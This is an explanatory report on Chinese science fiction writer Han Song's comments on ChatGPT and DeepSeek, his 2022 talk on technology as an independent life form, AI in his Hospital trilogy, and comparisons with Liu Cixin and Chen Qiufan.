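# Han Song on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2022

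## Who Han Song is and where he has spoken about AI

Han Song (born 1965) is a Chinese science fiction writer and a journalist at Xinhua, China's state news agency. Outside China he is best known for the Hospital trilogy, three novels in which the world becomes a hospital. For much of his career he has been interested in machines and what technology does to the people who use it. He has made few known public comments about the AI chatbots that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The main one is from a 2025 New York Times interview, in which he talked about writing with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. A talk and an essay from shortly before ChatGPT's release show his views on technology and China at the time.

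### Career and books

Han comes from Chongqing, in southwest China. His father, also a journalist, brought home science magazines and books, according to Wikipedia's *Han Song (writer)*. Han studied English and journalism at Wuhan University from 1984 to 1991 and joined Xinhua in 1991, according to the entry *Han Song* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. The same entry describes him as an editor and contributor at Oriental Outlook Weekly, a government-owned magazine, where he covers social trends and new science. Some of that journalism went into his 1997 book *Artificial Humans*, also titled *Can We Clone Humans?*, which is about cloning, not AI.

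His fiction goes back further than the Xinhua job. He began writing in 1982, according to the introduction to *Han Song: Reality has become increasingly science fiction-like*, a talk of his that the newsletter Pekingnology posted in English. His first notable success was "Gravestone of the Universe", which the Taiwanese magazine Huanxiang published in 1991. Some pages give 1981, and Wikipedia's is one of them, although its own list of his short stories has 1991. The earlier date would make him 15 or 16 at the time, and would put the story before he had started writing. The mistake probably comes from a ten-year delay: The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports that mainland readers had to wait a decade for the story in book form, reputedly because it was so dark. (Even that is not quite tidy, since the entry also lists a Beijing collection with the same title from 1998.)

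Han's novel *2066: Red Star Over America* (2000) imagines a dominant China sending a team to a collapsing United States to spread civilisation through the board game Go. Terrorists attack the World Trade Center during the decisive match, and the Los Angeles Times noted in *Cultural Exchange* (2012) that the book appeared a year before the real attack. In *Red Ocean* (2004), genetically engineered humans live under the sea to escape ecological disaster on land. *Subway* (2010), which turns the Beijing metro into a nightmare, forms a trilogy with *High-Speed Rail* and *Orbits*. *Hospital* (2016), *Exorcism* (2017) and *Dead Souls* (2018) form a second trilogy. The literary scholar Mingwei Song, outlining it for Wellesley Magazine, describes a China of lockdowns and quarantines in which illness is the normal condition and artificial intelligence has a part in the plot.

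The trilogy, which features AI, came out in Chinese between four and six years before ChatGPT existed. Michael Berry, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, translated all three volumes into English. The English editions began to appear in March 2023, when ChatGPT was being widely discussed, so their dates can give the false impression that Han wrote the books in response to it.

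Han has won China's Galaxy Award for science fiction six times and the Xingyun Award for Chinese-language science fiction more than once. In 2012 the Los Angeles Times called him China's premier science fiction writer. Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem* and is much better known abroad, has said that his own science fiction is two-dimensional while Han's is three-dimensional, the top of the pyramid. The quote comes from a book's publicity, so it may be exaggerated. Han was still being named alongside Liu in March 2026, when a speaker at a Beijing event for younger writers credited the first wave of the new Chinese science fiction to Liu, Han and Wang Jinkang, among others (China Daily, 2026).

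It is harder to establish how much of his work mainland readers can buy. Wikipedia, relying on a 2012 Los Angeles Times article, states that most of it is banned in mainland China. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction reports that many of his works soon vanish from bookshelves, and that the authorities swiftly banned "My Fatherland Does Not Dream" (2007), a story in which the state drugs its citizens so that they work harder and forget atrocities. Banned texts survive in unofficial copies online, in the Chinese diaspora and in Japanese translation. But Shanghai publishers released *Subway* in 2010, a new version of the *2066* novel in 2012 and the entire Hospital trilogy between 2016 and 2018. The claim that most of his work is banned therefore describes 2012 at best. Evidence since then suggests that his fiction is hard to publish and sometimes disappears after publication, but is not under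 a general ban. He has kept his job throughout, and the encyclopedia suggests that this is partly why he can shrug off his books' disappearance.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other material on request, after training on large amounts of existing material. Software that generates text is usually a large language model. Xu (2023), in *缺乏知识图谱构建能力的ChatGPT* ("ChatGPT, which lacks the ability to build knowledge graphs"), explains the training for Chinese readers. Engineers feed the system a huge quantity of text, cut into small units called tokens, and the system learns which tokens tend to follow which. It can then predict that the Chinese for "but also" will come after the Chinese for "not only", though nobody has taught it grammar. Next, people supply model answers and train the system towards responses that score well. The trained system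 can hold a conversation and write a short story.

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Mackenzie (2023) wrote in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧* ("Surprising advances in generative artificial intelligence prompt amazement, and worries") that many users thought it had both passed the Turing test and made the test obsolete. A machine passes the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, if it can convince people in conversation that it is human.

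DeepSeek is the name of a Chinese company and its chatbot. Liang Wenfeng, who had earlier started the quantitative trading firm High-Flyer, founded the company in July 2023, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. It became widely known in January 2025. The Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* (2025) reports that the American chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on January 27, then the largest one-day loss by any company.

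Remarks Han Song made before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 cannot be about ChatGPT, even if they seem to fit it well.

### The statements

The New York Times published Vivian Wang's profile of Han, "A Science Fiction Writer Wrestles With China's Rise, and His Own Decline", on 27 May 2025. According to the brief summary in Wikipedia's article, Han told her that he began using DeepSeek to help him write stories after he was diagnosed with dementia, and that his feelings about the results have changed over time.

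Han Song's essay *站在新起點上的「中托邦」* ("'Sinotopia' at a new starting point") was written about a year before ChatGPT was released and does not mention it. *Twenty-First Century*, a journal of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, printed the essay in December 2022, when ChatGPT was days or weeks old (Han, 2022). But the current news Han mentions is from October 2021, including a gas explosion in Shenyang and a night on which two online hosts sold some 18 billion yuan of goods. He also writes of Chengdu's bid for the 2023 World Science Fiction Convention as if it were undecided, and Chengdu won that bid in December 2021. The essay is clearly his, since the closing author's note gives his name and lists *Subway* and the Hospital trilogy among his books.

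Han gave the talk in January 2022 at Technology Innovation Week for Good, an event held by the Chinese internet company Tencent. ChatGPT was released ten months later, so he did not have it in mind when he said that technology is breaking free of human control. The English version can be misleading because Pekingnology posted it between March and November 2023, when anyone reading that line would have thought of ChatGPT. The post can be dated from its introduction, which refers to the publication of *Hospital* in March 2023 and describes *Exorcism*, which came out that November, as forthcoming.

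| Date | Venue | Form | Language | Subject | Text or report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Since ChatGPT** | | | | | |
| 27 May 2025 | The New York Times, profile by Vivian Wang | Interview | Published in English | Writing stories with DeepSeek | Summary in Wikipedia |
| **Baseline, before ChatGPT** | | | | | |
| Autumn 2021, printed December 2022 | Twenty-First Century, no. 194 | Essay | Chinese | Science fiction and China's possible futures | Full text, *站在新起點上的「中托邦」* |
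| January 2022 | Tencent's Technology Innovation Week for Good | Talk | English version, posted 2023 | Technology and the future as independent forms of life | Full text of the English version, Han |

One entry in four years is very little for a writer with his interests. The list leaves out several other items that only appear to belong in it.

In April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, the American magazine Clarkesworld published *Buddhas in the Machine*, an interview by Arley Sorg with Han and his translator Berry. It is the best lead for an early comment from Han on chatbots, but the title is not evidence that they discussed the subject. The interview's entry on the bibliographic site Author Wars lists only the people involved and the issue.

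Future Science Fiction Digest lists a piece by Han called "Let Us Keep Writing", which it classes as fiction and dates 15 December 2022. Han probably wrote the story before ChatGPT's release two weeks earlier, since that is a short time to write and publish a story, so the title is probably not a reply to the chatbot.

In late 2025, Han sat on a panel at the Taishan Fantasy Conference with Liu Cixin, Wang Jinkang and the Hugo Award winner Hai Ya. Wang Wenjie (2026) compiled selected highlights for a popular science newspaper in *科幻创作如何讲好中国故事* ("How science fiction can tell China's stories well"). Hai Ya said that AI is an old theme in science fiction but feels new to writers now that it threatens their livelihood. Liu mentioned technology's alienation of people as one of the subjects American science fiction had turned to. In the published highlights, Han talked about Lu Xun rather than AI.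 He said the early twentieth-century writer's darkness had impressed him more than his social criticism, and he discussed how people find a way out when they face a dark and cold universe. The moderator had asked him about Lu Xun, which partly explains this, and he may have said more than the newspaper printed.

Liu's position is easier to find. He told the People's Daily in October 2026 that AI points to the future of Earth's civilisation and that this future may not belong to humans, according to Chen (2026), in *AI points to the future of Earth’s civilization*, a report for the state-run Global Times. The record contains nothing so direct from Han. That doesn't mean he has nothing to say, because the record is weakest in Chinese, the language in which he writes and mostly appears in public. It includes no posts from Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, and no convention speeches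 about AI, where one would expect to find an offhand remark about ChatGPT.

### How far each source can be trusted

The Tencent talk is long enough to give Han's whole argument in his own order, but the English version is a less reliable guide to his wording. It attributes a remark to "Sir Arthur Charles, the British science fiction writer", who must be Arthur C. Clarke, and its introduction turns *Red Ocean* into *The Red Sea*. Given such errors, no conclusion should rest on a single English word. This matters for a term such as *yihua*, which is usually translated as "alienation" but can also mean turning into something alien. The translator has to choose one meaning, and the reader cannot see the choice. Han also returns several times to "benevolence", probably at least partly as a courtesy to his hosts, since the event was devoted to technology "for Good".

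This report draws on the New York Times interview through a Wikipedia editor's summary of the resulting profile. Han studied English and has translated his own fiction, so he and the journalist, Wang, may have spoken in Chinese or English. The summary doesn't quote him on DeepSeek, and the Wikipedia article containing it gives the wrong date for "Gravestone of the Universe". It is good enough to establish that he uses DeepSeek and roughly how he feels about it, but not to judge fine distinctions of tone, which matter a lot with Han.

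Fiction is even weaker evidence. A plot shows what Han found worth imagining when he wrote it, and a machine in a novel need not behave as he expects real machines to. Wikipedia quotes the New York Times as saying that he cares less about devices such as AI than about "how people respond to new technologies". If that is right, the Hospital books may help explain what worries him, but we can't infer his opinion of ChatGPT from them.

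Han works for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. PEN America's author page, *Han Song*, describes him as a man "whose job forces him to observe much and say little" and who turned to science fiction as an outlet. The author's note in the Hong Kong journal doesn't mention Xinhua and calls him a science fiction writer. There is no sign that he speaks for the agency when he discusses technology. Still, a state journalist has more to lose from criticising Chinese policy than from praising it, so his criticisms are probably the better guide to what he thinks. His praise is difficult to interpret. In the Twenty-First Century essay he calls the flourishing of science fiction a great achievement of the Chinese Communist Party, and adds that without Deng Xiaoping and the economic reforms there would be no *Three-Body Problem* and no Han Song. He may well mean it, since he recalls going hungry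 as a child. He ends the same essay by wondering whether Chinese science fiction will fall silent in a real war.

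## Whether AI outdoes the human writer

Han has said that DeepSeek sometimes wrote better stories than he did. The record has nothing stronger from him about AI surpassing people. It would be easy to read more into the remark, because "AI surpasses humans" can mean at least three things:

- An AI system writes a better story than a person on a given occasion.
- AI makes the human writer unnecessary.
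- AI exceeds human intelligence in general.

Whether AI writes better than people is a separate question from whether it will replace them or whether they will keep writing. A publisher might replace its authors with a machine that writes slightly worse if the machine were much cheaper, and a writer can carry on after a machine has overtaken him. *Even if AI out-writes me, I'll keep writing* (Zhang, 2025), a report for Xinhua, Han's employer, covers a forum at the Beijing International Book Fair. The title is a quote from the spy novelist Mai Jia, one of the panellists. He could keep that promise even if publishers no longer needed him.

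### What Han said about DeepSeek

According to Wikipedia's summary of the May 2025 New York Times profile, Han began using DeepSeek to help him write stories after he was diagnosed with dementia. At first he was dispirited that the chatbot sometimes produced better stories than his own, but by the time of the interview he regarded it as merely a tool.

Han has said that DeepSeek sometimes writes better stories than he does. This is his own opinion, and independent readers might have judged differently. It is also unclear what he thought was better. DeepSeek could have written smoother sentences or thought of a stronger ending, which would be quite different discoveries for a novelist. The summary mentions the diagnosis only as coming before he started using DeepSeek, so using it to explain his judgement of the stories would be speculation.

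If Han started using DeepSeek in January 2025, when most people first heard of it, he went from dispirited to matter-of-fact in about four months. He was probably comparing himself with the DeepSeek of early 2025. Language models have improved a lot since then, so he may no longer choose the word "sometimes".

Han changed his mind about what DeepSeek was to him, but he may still think that it sometimes writes better than he does.

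Han has not said that AI makes writers unnecessary. His use of a chatbot to help with his stories suggests that he thinks he still has something to contribute, though it is little evidence of whether publishers will agree. He has made no known statement about general intelligence. His 2022 talk about technology escaping human control does not show that he expects AI to surpass human intelligence, since a technology can escape control without being cleverer than the people who made it.

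### Whether a better writer can be only a tool

Han describes DeepSeek as a tool, and a tool can outdo its user without discouraging them. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than the engineer who owns it, but its answer is only one step in designing a bridge, whereas a story is the writer's whole product. If DeepSeek can write a finished story, and a better one than Han can, calling it a tool only makes sense if he contributes something else.

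Human writers may still contribute judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Han and DeepSeek each write a story for each of ten ideas, and DeepSeek's is better four times. If Han can tell which is better, he ends up with a better story in six cases than if he always used DeepSeek's version. If DeepSeek's is better nine times, his judgement improves only one story, and if it is better all ten times, his judgement improves none. The case for calling AI "merely a tool" therefore gets weaker as AI improves, at least when the writer is choosing between drafts. Writers can also use judgement to revise a draft, which this example ignores. Han seems to have the judgement he needs for now, since he could only have been dispirited by a better story if he recognised it as better.

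Another candidate is the choice of subject. In Wang Wenjie's extracts from the Taishan panel in late 2025, Han said that Lu Xun and Chinese avant-garde literature had perhaps influenced him more deeply than science fiction had. Scenes from Lu Xun stayed with him, such as a bun soaked in human blood and a child eaten by wolves. When he read Liu Cixin's *The Wandering Earth*, a scene in which several thousand people are executed together on the ice made him feel that he was back in Lu Xun's world. He said he has always wanted to use science fiction to express how people find a way out of such darkness. A writer brings this kind of concern to a chatbot before it generates any text. DeepSeek could also propose subjects, and Han could use his judgement to choose among them, but it could not give him his own reason for wanting to write about one of them for forty years.

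In a newspaper essay arguing that humans were imitating AI long before it existed, Liu Fusheng (刘复生, 2025) doubts that most good writing still needs experience. He argues that an ordinary writer absorbs a large stock of earlier texts, learns the conventions and recombines them. A language model does the same thing in principle, but faster and with a much bigger stock, so it can "defeat" most writers in a field people thought belonged to genius. He is cheerful about this because he thinks the shock gives literature a chance to be reborn.

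His argument probably explains a lot of competent fiction. It is weaker as a general account, because we can call any human story formulaic once a machine has matched it. It also fits Han awkwardly. He has written about cannibalism on subway trains and is not an obvious example of a conventional writer, yet DeepSeek sometimes wrote stories that he thought were better than his own.

The same fact is a problem for people who think AI writing is too typical to be good. The headline of Li's *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer* (2026) summarizes the novelist Chen Qiufan's view that AI works are "too smooth" and that literature needs "friction". The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued that language models produce uninteresting art because they average or imitate other writers' choices, according to China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain future in writing* (2025). A Chinese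 writer named Hao, whom Sixth Tone interviewed about her AI-assisted work, wrote in 2025 that AI tends toward "conformity".

This is partly right, since a system trained to predict text will lean towards the usual. But its later training can reward responses that aren't average, and users can ask for something strange. Han's own fiction is not smooth, so if AI stories were always too smooth to be good, he should have been one of the last writers to find them better than his. He may have admired the smoothness itself, but the summary is too short to tell.

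Human writers remain responsible for their work whether or not AI writes better. Hao insists that "every line was ultimately written by me", and plans to label her future publications as created with AI assistance. Such statements are hard to check. According to one remark in the China Daily article, authors who stick to human writing will need to prove it, which could be difficult. Responsibility is a more concrete concern for Han than for most writers, since much of his work has been banned in mainland China. If he wrote a story with DeepSeek's help and the censors objected, he would have to answer for it. That accountability alone wouldn't make him the story's writer, since a publisher is accountable too.

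"Merely a tool" is a reasonable description if Han supplies the idea, rejects bad drafts and rewrites the rest, but not if he types one line and sends off the result. Wikipedia says he uses DeepSeek "to help him write stories", which suggests something closer to the first case. Mo Yan, China's first Nobel laureate in literature, takes a similar position. Sixth Tone reports that he accepts AI as a tool that assists writers but thinks no ambitious writer should give in to the pressure.

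### Liu Cixin

Liu Cixin, Han's friend and rival in the rankings of Chinese science fiction, has gone much further than Han, though he began cautiously. In a live-streamed interview on 31 May 2023, he said that he had used ChatGPT to help compose a speech, and that this had strengthened his belief that it could replace certain human activities. Tracy Qu reported in the South China Morning Post that he did not expect it to lead to "AI-ruled humans like what happens in science fiction".

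In March 2025, at the China Science Fiction Convention in Beijing, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Liu Cixin whether DeepSeek could replace science fiction writers. He said AI might do so in ten to twenty years, according to Global Times' *AI possibly replacing writers in 10-20 years* (2025). Han is not known to have made a similar prediction, and in May 2025 he described DeepSeek as a tool. The two views are compatible, since Han was talking about the present and Liu about 2035 to 2045.

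Liu's remarks of October 2026 concern intelligence in general. According to Chen Xi's report of his People's Daily interview, Liu thinks the future of Earth's civilisation may not belong to humans, because human intelligence and strength are limited and evolution prepared people for the Earth, not the universe. AI may therefore carry the civilisation further than they can, and Liu thinks such a future would "still" be meaningful.

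The biological point is reasonable, but human limits don't show that AI has none, so Han's argument also depends on a forecast of how far AI will go. It also depends on the judgement that a civilisation can lose its people and still be worth having, which readers may reject even if they accept the forecast. The argument doesn't quite reverse his position in 2023, when he denied that AI would rule over people, because AI could be humanity's successor without ruling over it.

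Liu and Han differ here in what they care about as well as in how much they claim. Both describe a dark, cold universe in their fiction, but Han wants to know how people can escape it, while Liu could apparently be content if something other than people escaped instead.

Liu is also reported to have said that DeepSeek writes more fluently than he does, and that the brain and a language model are less different than people wish. These remarks would bring him closer to Han on the quality of AI writing, but their date and setting are uncertain, so they are weak evidence. The remark on fluency would also be narrower than Han's, because a fluent story can still be bad.

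### Chen Qiufan

Chen Qiufan is more sceptical than Liu about AI as an author, though he has worked with it longer than most of his colleagues. He began experimenting with AI in his fiction in 2017, and has used models to extend plots and to play different characters in dialogue. He wrote *AI 2041* with the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee. The book combines ten stories about AI, each set in a different culture, with technical explanations.

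In November 2026, at a symposium in Moscow called "Creating the Future", Chen told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that AI might become "a great science fiction writer", but not within the next ten years. He explained that AI has no intentions of its own at present and can't begin any task unless someone instructs it. Sputnik's Chinese report paraphrases nearly all of this, so the exact wording may not be his.

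Chen's reason is a better argument about authorship than about quality. If DeepSeek has no intentions, somebody else has to decide that there will be a story, and in Han's case this is Han. That fits "merely a tool", but it doesn't follow that the story will be worse. An instruction can also be as brief as "write a good story", which leaves the subject, the plot and every sentence to the machine. Chen's explanation, as reported, doesn't seem to account for the ten years either, since a lack of intentions might be permanent, or engineers might find a way round it by 2028.

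His view of AI's present ability can be reconciled with that of Han, a leading science fiction writer who says that DeepSeek has sometimes written better stories than he has. Great writers also produce weak stories, and a machine could beat some of those without being a great writer itself, since greatness usually belongs to a body of work. Chen's forecast is also closer to Liu's than it sounds. Ten years from November 2026 is late 2036, near the start of the period in which Liu thought AI might replace writers, and a machine could replace many of them without being great.

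Chen and Han do seem to disagree over the word "tool". Chen Qiufan's 2025 paper on science fiction in the age of AI describes large generative models as turning from tools into collaborators. In Moscow, he explained how this complicates authorship. A story that AI produces might belong to the machine or derive from the human writing that trained it, and the engineers behind the model also had a part in it. One could call the story a collective work or recognise a non-human author. Chen regards the question as both legal and ethical, and left it open. If Han means "merely a tool" to cover authorship at all, his answer is that the story belongs to him.

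## Technology as a separate form of life

In his January 2022 talk at the Tencent event, Han described technology as a new form of life that was breaking free of the people who made it. Three years later, he said nearly the opposite about DeepSeek, calling it merely a tool. The 2022 description resembles what Karl Marx called alienation. The usual Chinese word for alienation, *yihua*, has a second meaning that suits Han's fiction even better, although he is not known to have used the word about generative AI.

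### Alienation

In *Alienation Redux*, Musto credits Marx with extending the concept of alienation from philosophy, religion and politics to the economy. Marx's *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844* begins from private property and competition, under which the worker sinks to the level of a commodity. Marx argues that what the worker makes then exists outside him and confronts him "as an autonomous power", and that the life he put into it comes back to him as "hostile and alien".

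Suppose a man works in a factory that makes looms. He doesn't own the looms, and whoever does can use them to drive down the pay of weavers like his sister. The more looms he makes, the worse off his family is. But a loom has power only because somebody owns it, and Marx adds that by making the product, the worker also creates domination by someone who did not make it.

The two characters of *yihua* mean roughly "strange" and "change into", and the word can mean alienation or turning into something alien. If a company trained a chatbot on novelists' books and publishers then used it to replace the novelists, that would be alienation in something like Marx's sense, even if the novelists did not change. The second sense would apply only if the novelists themselves changed, for example by losing the ability to write without the chatbot.

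No known text by Han applies either sense to generative AI. The word "alienation" doesn't appear in the English version of the Tencent talk, although the translator may have rendered *yihua* some other way. His complaint that borrowed technology would turn the Chinese into monsters is close to the second sense, but it dates from 2011. The label therefore comes from his readers, who don't always apply it to machines. In a review of *Hospital*, for example, Mingwei Song (2023) calls China's reality "alienated", referring to a society that realistic fiction struggles to describe.

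Other Chinese writers did make this kind of argument about chatbots quite early. Shen (2023) wrote a September column for Xinmin Weekly after attending a financial technology conference in Shanghai, where a computer science professor warned that ChatGPT and similar systems were taking away people's ability to write. Shen drew on Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master leaves all the work of shaping things to the slave, so the slave develops as a person and the master stops developing. Shen argues that people think they are using AI as a servant, but they may be the slaves if they lose the ability to write and their interest in writing.

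The comparison is imperfect, since Hegel's slave gains something from the work and a language model may gain nothing. This difference hardly affects Shen's worry, because the master can grow weaker whether or not the servant benefits. How much of the work people hand over matters more, since someone who asks a chatbot to check a draft is still writing. Shen's column describes generative AI as alienation more clearly than anything Han is known to have said.

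### The argument of the Tencent talk

Pekingnology's English version of the talk contains an argument with four steps, though Han doesn't set them out in a row:

1. People have always made technology in order to shape the future.
2. Technology is becoming an independent form of life that evolves by itself.
3. Machines are growing more like people, and people more like machines.
4. Human survival therefore depends on "mutual benevolence" between technology and the future.

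The first premise is hard to dispute, but Han adds the strange qualification that the future may not want to be changed. He suspects that the future has become an independent form of life, which ignores human schedules and invades the present at its own speed. He then says that technology is "similarly" evolving into another form of life. In the English translation, he writes "I suspect" about the future but states the claim about technology without a qualifier. The translation isn't good enough to support much of a conclusion from that difference.

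He gives little evidence for the second premise. The pandemic, which he calls a challenge to human imagination, had shaken him most. He also mentions a fatal subway flood, a race in which runners froze to death and power rationing that affected millions. These events show that people are bad at predicting what will happen to them, and perhaps at controlling it. They don't show that technology evolves by itself, since the only thing in his examples that did so was a virus.

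The third premise comes from an earlier part of the talk, about how fragile modern systems are. Hackers had easily broken into the control systems of smart cars in tests, and Han expected the same trouble with drones and medical equipment. As machines and people come to resemble each other, he says, benevolence means staying humble and alert. As examples of people becoming more like machines, he cites genetic engineering and the mobile phone, which he compares to a new organ, like the eyes or the liver.

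The phone is a better example of people depending on technology than of people becoming more like it, just as a diabetic depends on insulin without coming to resemble it. Liu Fusheng's claim that writers were already recombining texts by rule before AI existed better supports the idea that people are becoming more like technology. If he is right, though, technology didn't cause the change, or at least AI didn't.

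The fourth step is the oddest, because the "mutual benevolence" is between technology and the future and leaves out people, whose survival is at stake. This could be read as a bleak joke about how little humans now matter, but Han's examples of benevolence elsewhere in the talk are all things people can do, such as holding back from an invention, going more slowly, or cleaning up after the last invention. This advice would be useless if technology had already escaped human control. He probably means that people are losing control of technology but have not yet lost it, which fits his wording that technology "is evolving" into independent life.

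Han gave the talk ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He listed artificial intelligence among the things that science fiction had predicted, alongside mobile phones, the internet and self-driving cars. He regarded robots that sweep floors and greet hotel guests as part of ordinary life, but said that a world full of intelligent robots "remains far off". He was also sceptical about how much computers could find out. He said that people who think big data puts everything within their grasp underestimate the universe, and cited the supercomputer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that answers the ultimate question with "42".

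Han said that the replacement for the metaverse, the shared virtual world that technology companies were then promoting, was "already brewing on the horizon". Within about a year, chatbots had replaced the metaverse as the industry's main enthusiasm. The remark sounds like a prediction, but Han named no successor. He was explaining that technologies don't last, which implies that something will replace chatbots too.

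### Whether anyone is still in charge

The second premise looks weaker when applied to generative AI, because we know who makes it. Companies decide to build these systems, buy the chips, choose the training data and sell the result. If a chatbot replaces workers, its owners could deflect blame by saying that "technology evolved". TIME (2023) described Ted Chiang as one of the sharpest critics of AI and "the corporations behind it". He argued that without structural economic changes, AI threatens to worsen inequality, weaken workers and strengthen a technology oligarchy.

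Chiang is much closer to Marx than Han is. Both Marx and Chiang describe an alien power that has owners, who in Chiang's account are shareholders. In his talk, Han mentions capital only in passing, as one of several things rushing towards the next new concept. One of China's largest technology companies hosted him, which may help explain why he says so little about it.

The trouble with calling technology a form of life is that it draws attention to the technology rather than the people responsible for it. The phrase doesn't strictly excuse them. A dog is an independent form of life, and we still blame its owner if it bites a child.

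Han's defenders can reply that AI now does a growing share of AI research. "Evolves by itself" was mostly a metaphor in January 2022, but it is less of one now that AI systems help to design and test the next ones. These systems make some of the choices that an engineer would have made then and could have explained.

Even if AI did 90% of the work on a new model, managers would still decide whether to start the project, how much to spend on it and whether to release the result. They would be responsible for the model, just as the owner of a fully automated factory is responsible for what the factory makes. This fits Chen Qiufan's remark in November 2026 that AI can't begin any task unless someone instructs it.

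The reply gets stronger if the managers stop understanding what they approve. Someone who signs off on research that nobody in the company can follow has authority but little control, and this will probably become more common as AI does more of the research. Han's premise would then be closer to true, but the companies would still be responsible.

Competition between companies can make a technology look as if it has a will of its own, even if AI itself plays no part in this. Each company might prefer to go more slowly but keep going because it expects its rivals to. The overall pace would then result from the companies' separate decisions, without anyone having chosen it. Governments could still change that pace by binding all the companies at once, so the problem differs from dealing with a new species.

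Taken literally, the second premise is false of today's generative AI, which depends on people for money, chips and electricity. But it is reasonable to say that no single person controls where the technology is going, and that AI has begun to contribute to its own development. This weaker version of the premise is enough to support Han's advice to go slowly.

### AI in the Hospital trilogy

The novels go much further than the talk. At the start of *Hospital*, Yang Wei, a government worker and part-time songwriter, goes to C City on business, drinks a bottle of mineral water in his hotel room and passes out. He wakes three days later, and hotel staff take him to a hospital, which turns out to have absorbed the city, the country and eventually the world.

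AI becomes important later in the trilogy. Mingwei Song describes the first novel as the closest to reality. The hospital civilisation later turns into a virtual world managed by algorithms, while doctors and patients are trapped on a gigantic hospital ship and a war approaches. In Wellesley Magazine's paraphrase of Song, artificial intelligence "morphs into the dictator".

This story resembles the Tencent talk in that people make a machine that then rules them. But Song also reports that in this world algorithms commit suicide and medical science turns into art. The machines seem to be as ill as everyone else, which makes the trilogy an unusual warning about AI taking over. Song reads it as a nightmare version of the modern Chinese faith that science would save the nation, one in which science has lost any purpose.

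The trilogy may not be mainly about AI either. Its translator, Michael Berry, suggests in The Paris Review's *Qishu* that readers can take the hospital to represent the Chinese Communist Party or the nation. Subashini Navaratnam, reviewing the first volume for Strange Horizons, reads the hospital as the state in general and also sees a criticism of Western capitalism. If the hospital is a government, an AI that becomes its dictator could be a comment on dictators. Han Song describes the novels' imagined China as a "program" with no interest except sustaining itself, a description that fits software and bureaucracies equally well.

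Alienation in Marx's sense fits the hospital better than it fits the AI. People built hospitals to cure the sick, but this one keeps patients ill so that they will stay. According to Asian Review of Books, the treatments only prolong illness, and dictionaries have replaced the word "freedom" with "treatment". The hospital's owner is harder to identify than the owner in Marx, unless it is the Party. The second sense of *yihua* also applies. The hospital abolishes families, edits genes and reprograms lives, and Yang Wei loses his old identity during his treatment. Song says Yang Wei's friend and fellow patient Bai Dai is "perhaps" a bioengineered cyborg, while Berry, in *My Favorite Bit*, calls her a "replicant".

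Machines have a gentler role in the prologue, which Berry says connects to the third volume. A human commander and a crew of rodent-like cyborgs fly to Mars in search of the Buddha. Buddhism has become the dominant belief on Earth after a terrible war, and devices help people meditate. Navaratnam quotes a passage in which even the birth of a Buddha obeys natural selection, so a candidate who lacks the right conditions is eliminated. The ship breaks up on arrival, and the expedition finds a ruined hospital.

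Author Wars lists the Clarkesworld interview as "Buddhas in the Machine", a title that may well allude to this prologue. We can't tell from the novel whether Han thinks real machines could help anyone towards enlightenment, because it also presents suffering as inescapable, and its seekers go to a place that manufactures suffering.

In *Michael Berry on Hospital*, Berry (2023) lists "a think piece about the future of AI technology" as one of seven things the trilogy's first volume might be, alongside a history of medicine and a web of literary references. He has also written twice that the trilogy or its first volume reads as if an AI "gone haywire" had produced it. This is a joke about the style, and it has little in common with the usual complaint about real chatbots, that their prose is too smooth.

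Han's own summary of *Hospital* is about illness and doesn't mention AI. He introduced the book in a blog post from around March 2023, which Berry quotes, to mark its English publication. He described a society that becomes a hospital and listed the six beliefs its citizens must hold, starting with "Everyone is sick". ChatGPT was about three months old, and he could easily have advertised the book as a prophecy about it. The post was about the first volume, where AI matters less, and Berry may not have quoted all of it. Still, it is one of the few things Han is known to have written about his fiction after ChatGPT appeared.

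### A new stage or more of the same

Han probably sees generative AI as a continuation of what he had already described, although he has not said so. He had imagined a ruling machine in *2066: Red Star Over America* (2000), in which China owes its success to Amando, an intelligence that plans citizens' lives and looks after their happiness. By 2018 a machine ruler had become a dictator in the trilogy, and by 2022 he was saying that technology as a whole was coming alive. ChatGPT arrived after he had reached that view, and he is not known to have treated it as special since.

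The best evidence that Han saw DeepSeek as the independent life form he described in 2022 is that its stories dispirited him. This suggests that the chatbot affected him, at least for a while, in a way that earlier software had not. But he then settled on "merely a tool", which would be unexpected from someone who thought that life form had arrived.

Calling DeepSeek "merely a tool" does not mean Han has withdrawn his earlier claim. He could regard DeepSeek as something he uses and still think that technology as a whole is escaping everyone's control. A driver can rightly regard a car as a tool, even though cars collectively reshape cities in ways that no driver chose.

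## What AI means for China

Han has made no known public statement about what generative AI means for China. Before ChatGPT, he said a lot about China and technology in general. He wanted the country to be powerful but feared what it was doing to its people to get there.

### "Alien entities"

Han's best-known remark on the subject comes from *The future is now*, a profile by Basu (2011) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. He told her that the Chinese wanted to be as powerful and developed as Western societies but had a different ethos, and that fast-track development did not agree with "core Asian values". He said that science, technology and modernization were not native to Chinese culture and were "like alien entities". If the Chinese bought into them, they would turn themselves into monsters, and he thought this was the only way to get along with Western notions of progress.

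That last point makes the remark bleaker than it looks in summaries. Han wanted the power and thought it required the technology, so he wasn't telling China to refuse it, but he thought the technology would deform the people who adopted it. He also told Basu that he often felt a crisis coming in the West, because Western society could not sustain itself on its present values. On this view, China was deforming itself to copy a model that might fail.

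According to Wikipedia, Han describes himself as a "staunch nationalist at heart". Basu puts the phrase in quotation marks without attributing it. The words are probably Han's, and they fit his remark that "we want to be as powerful".

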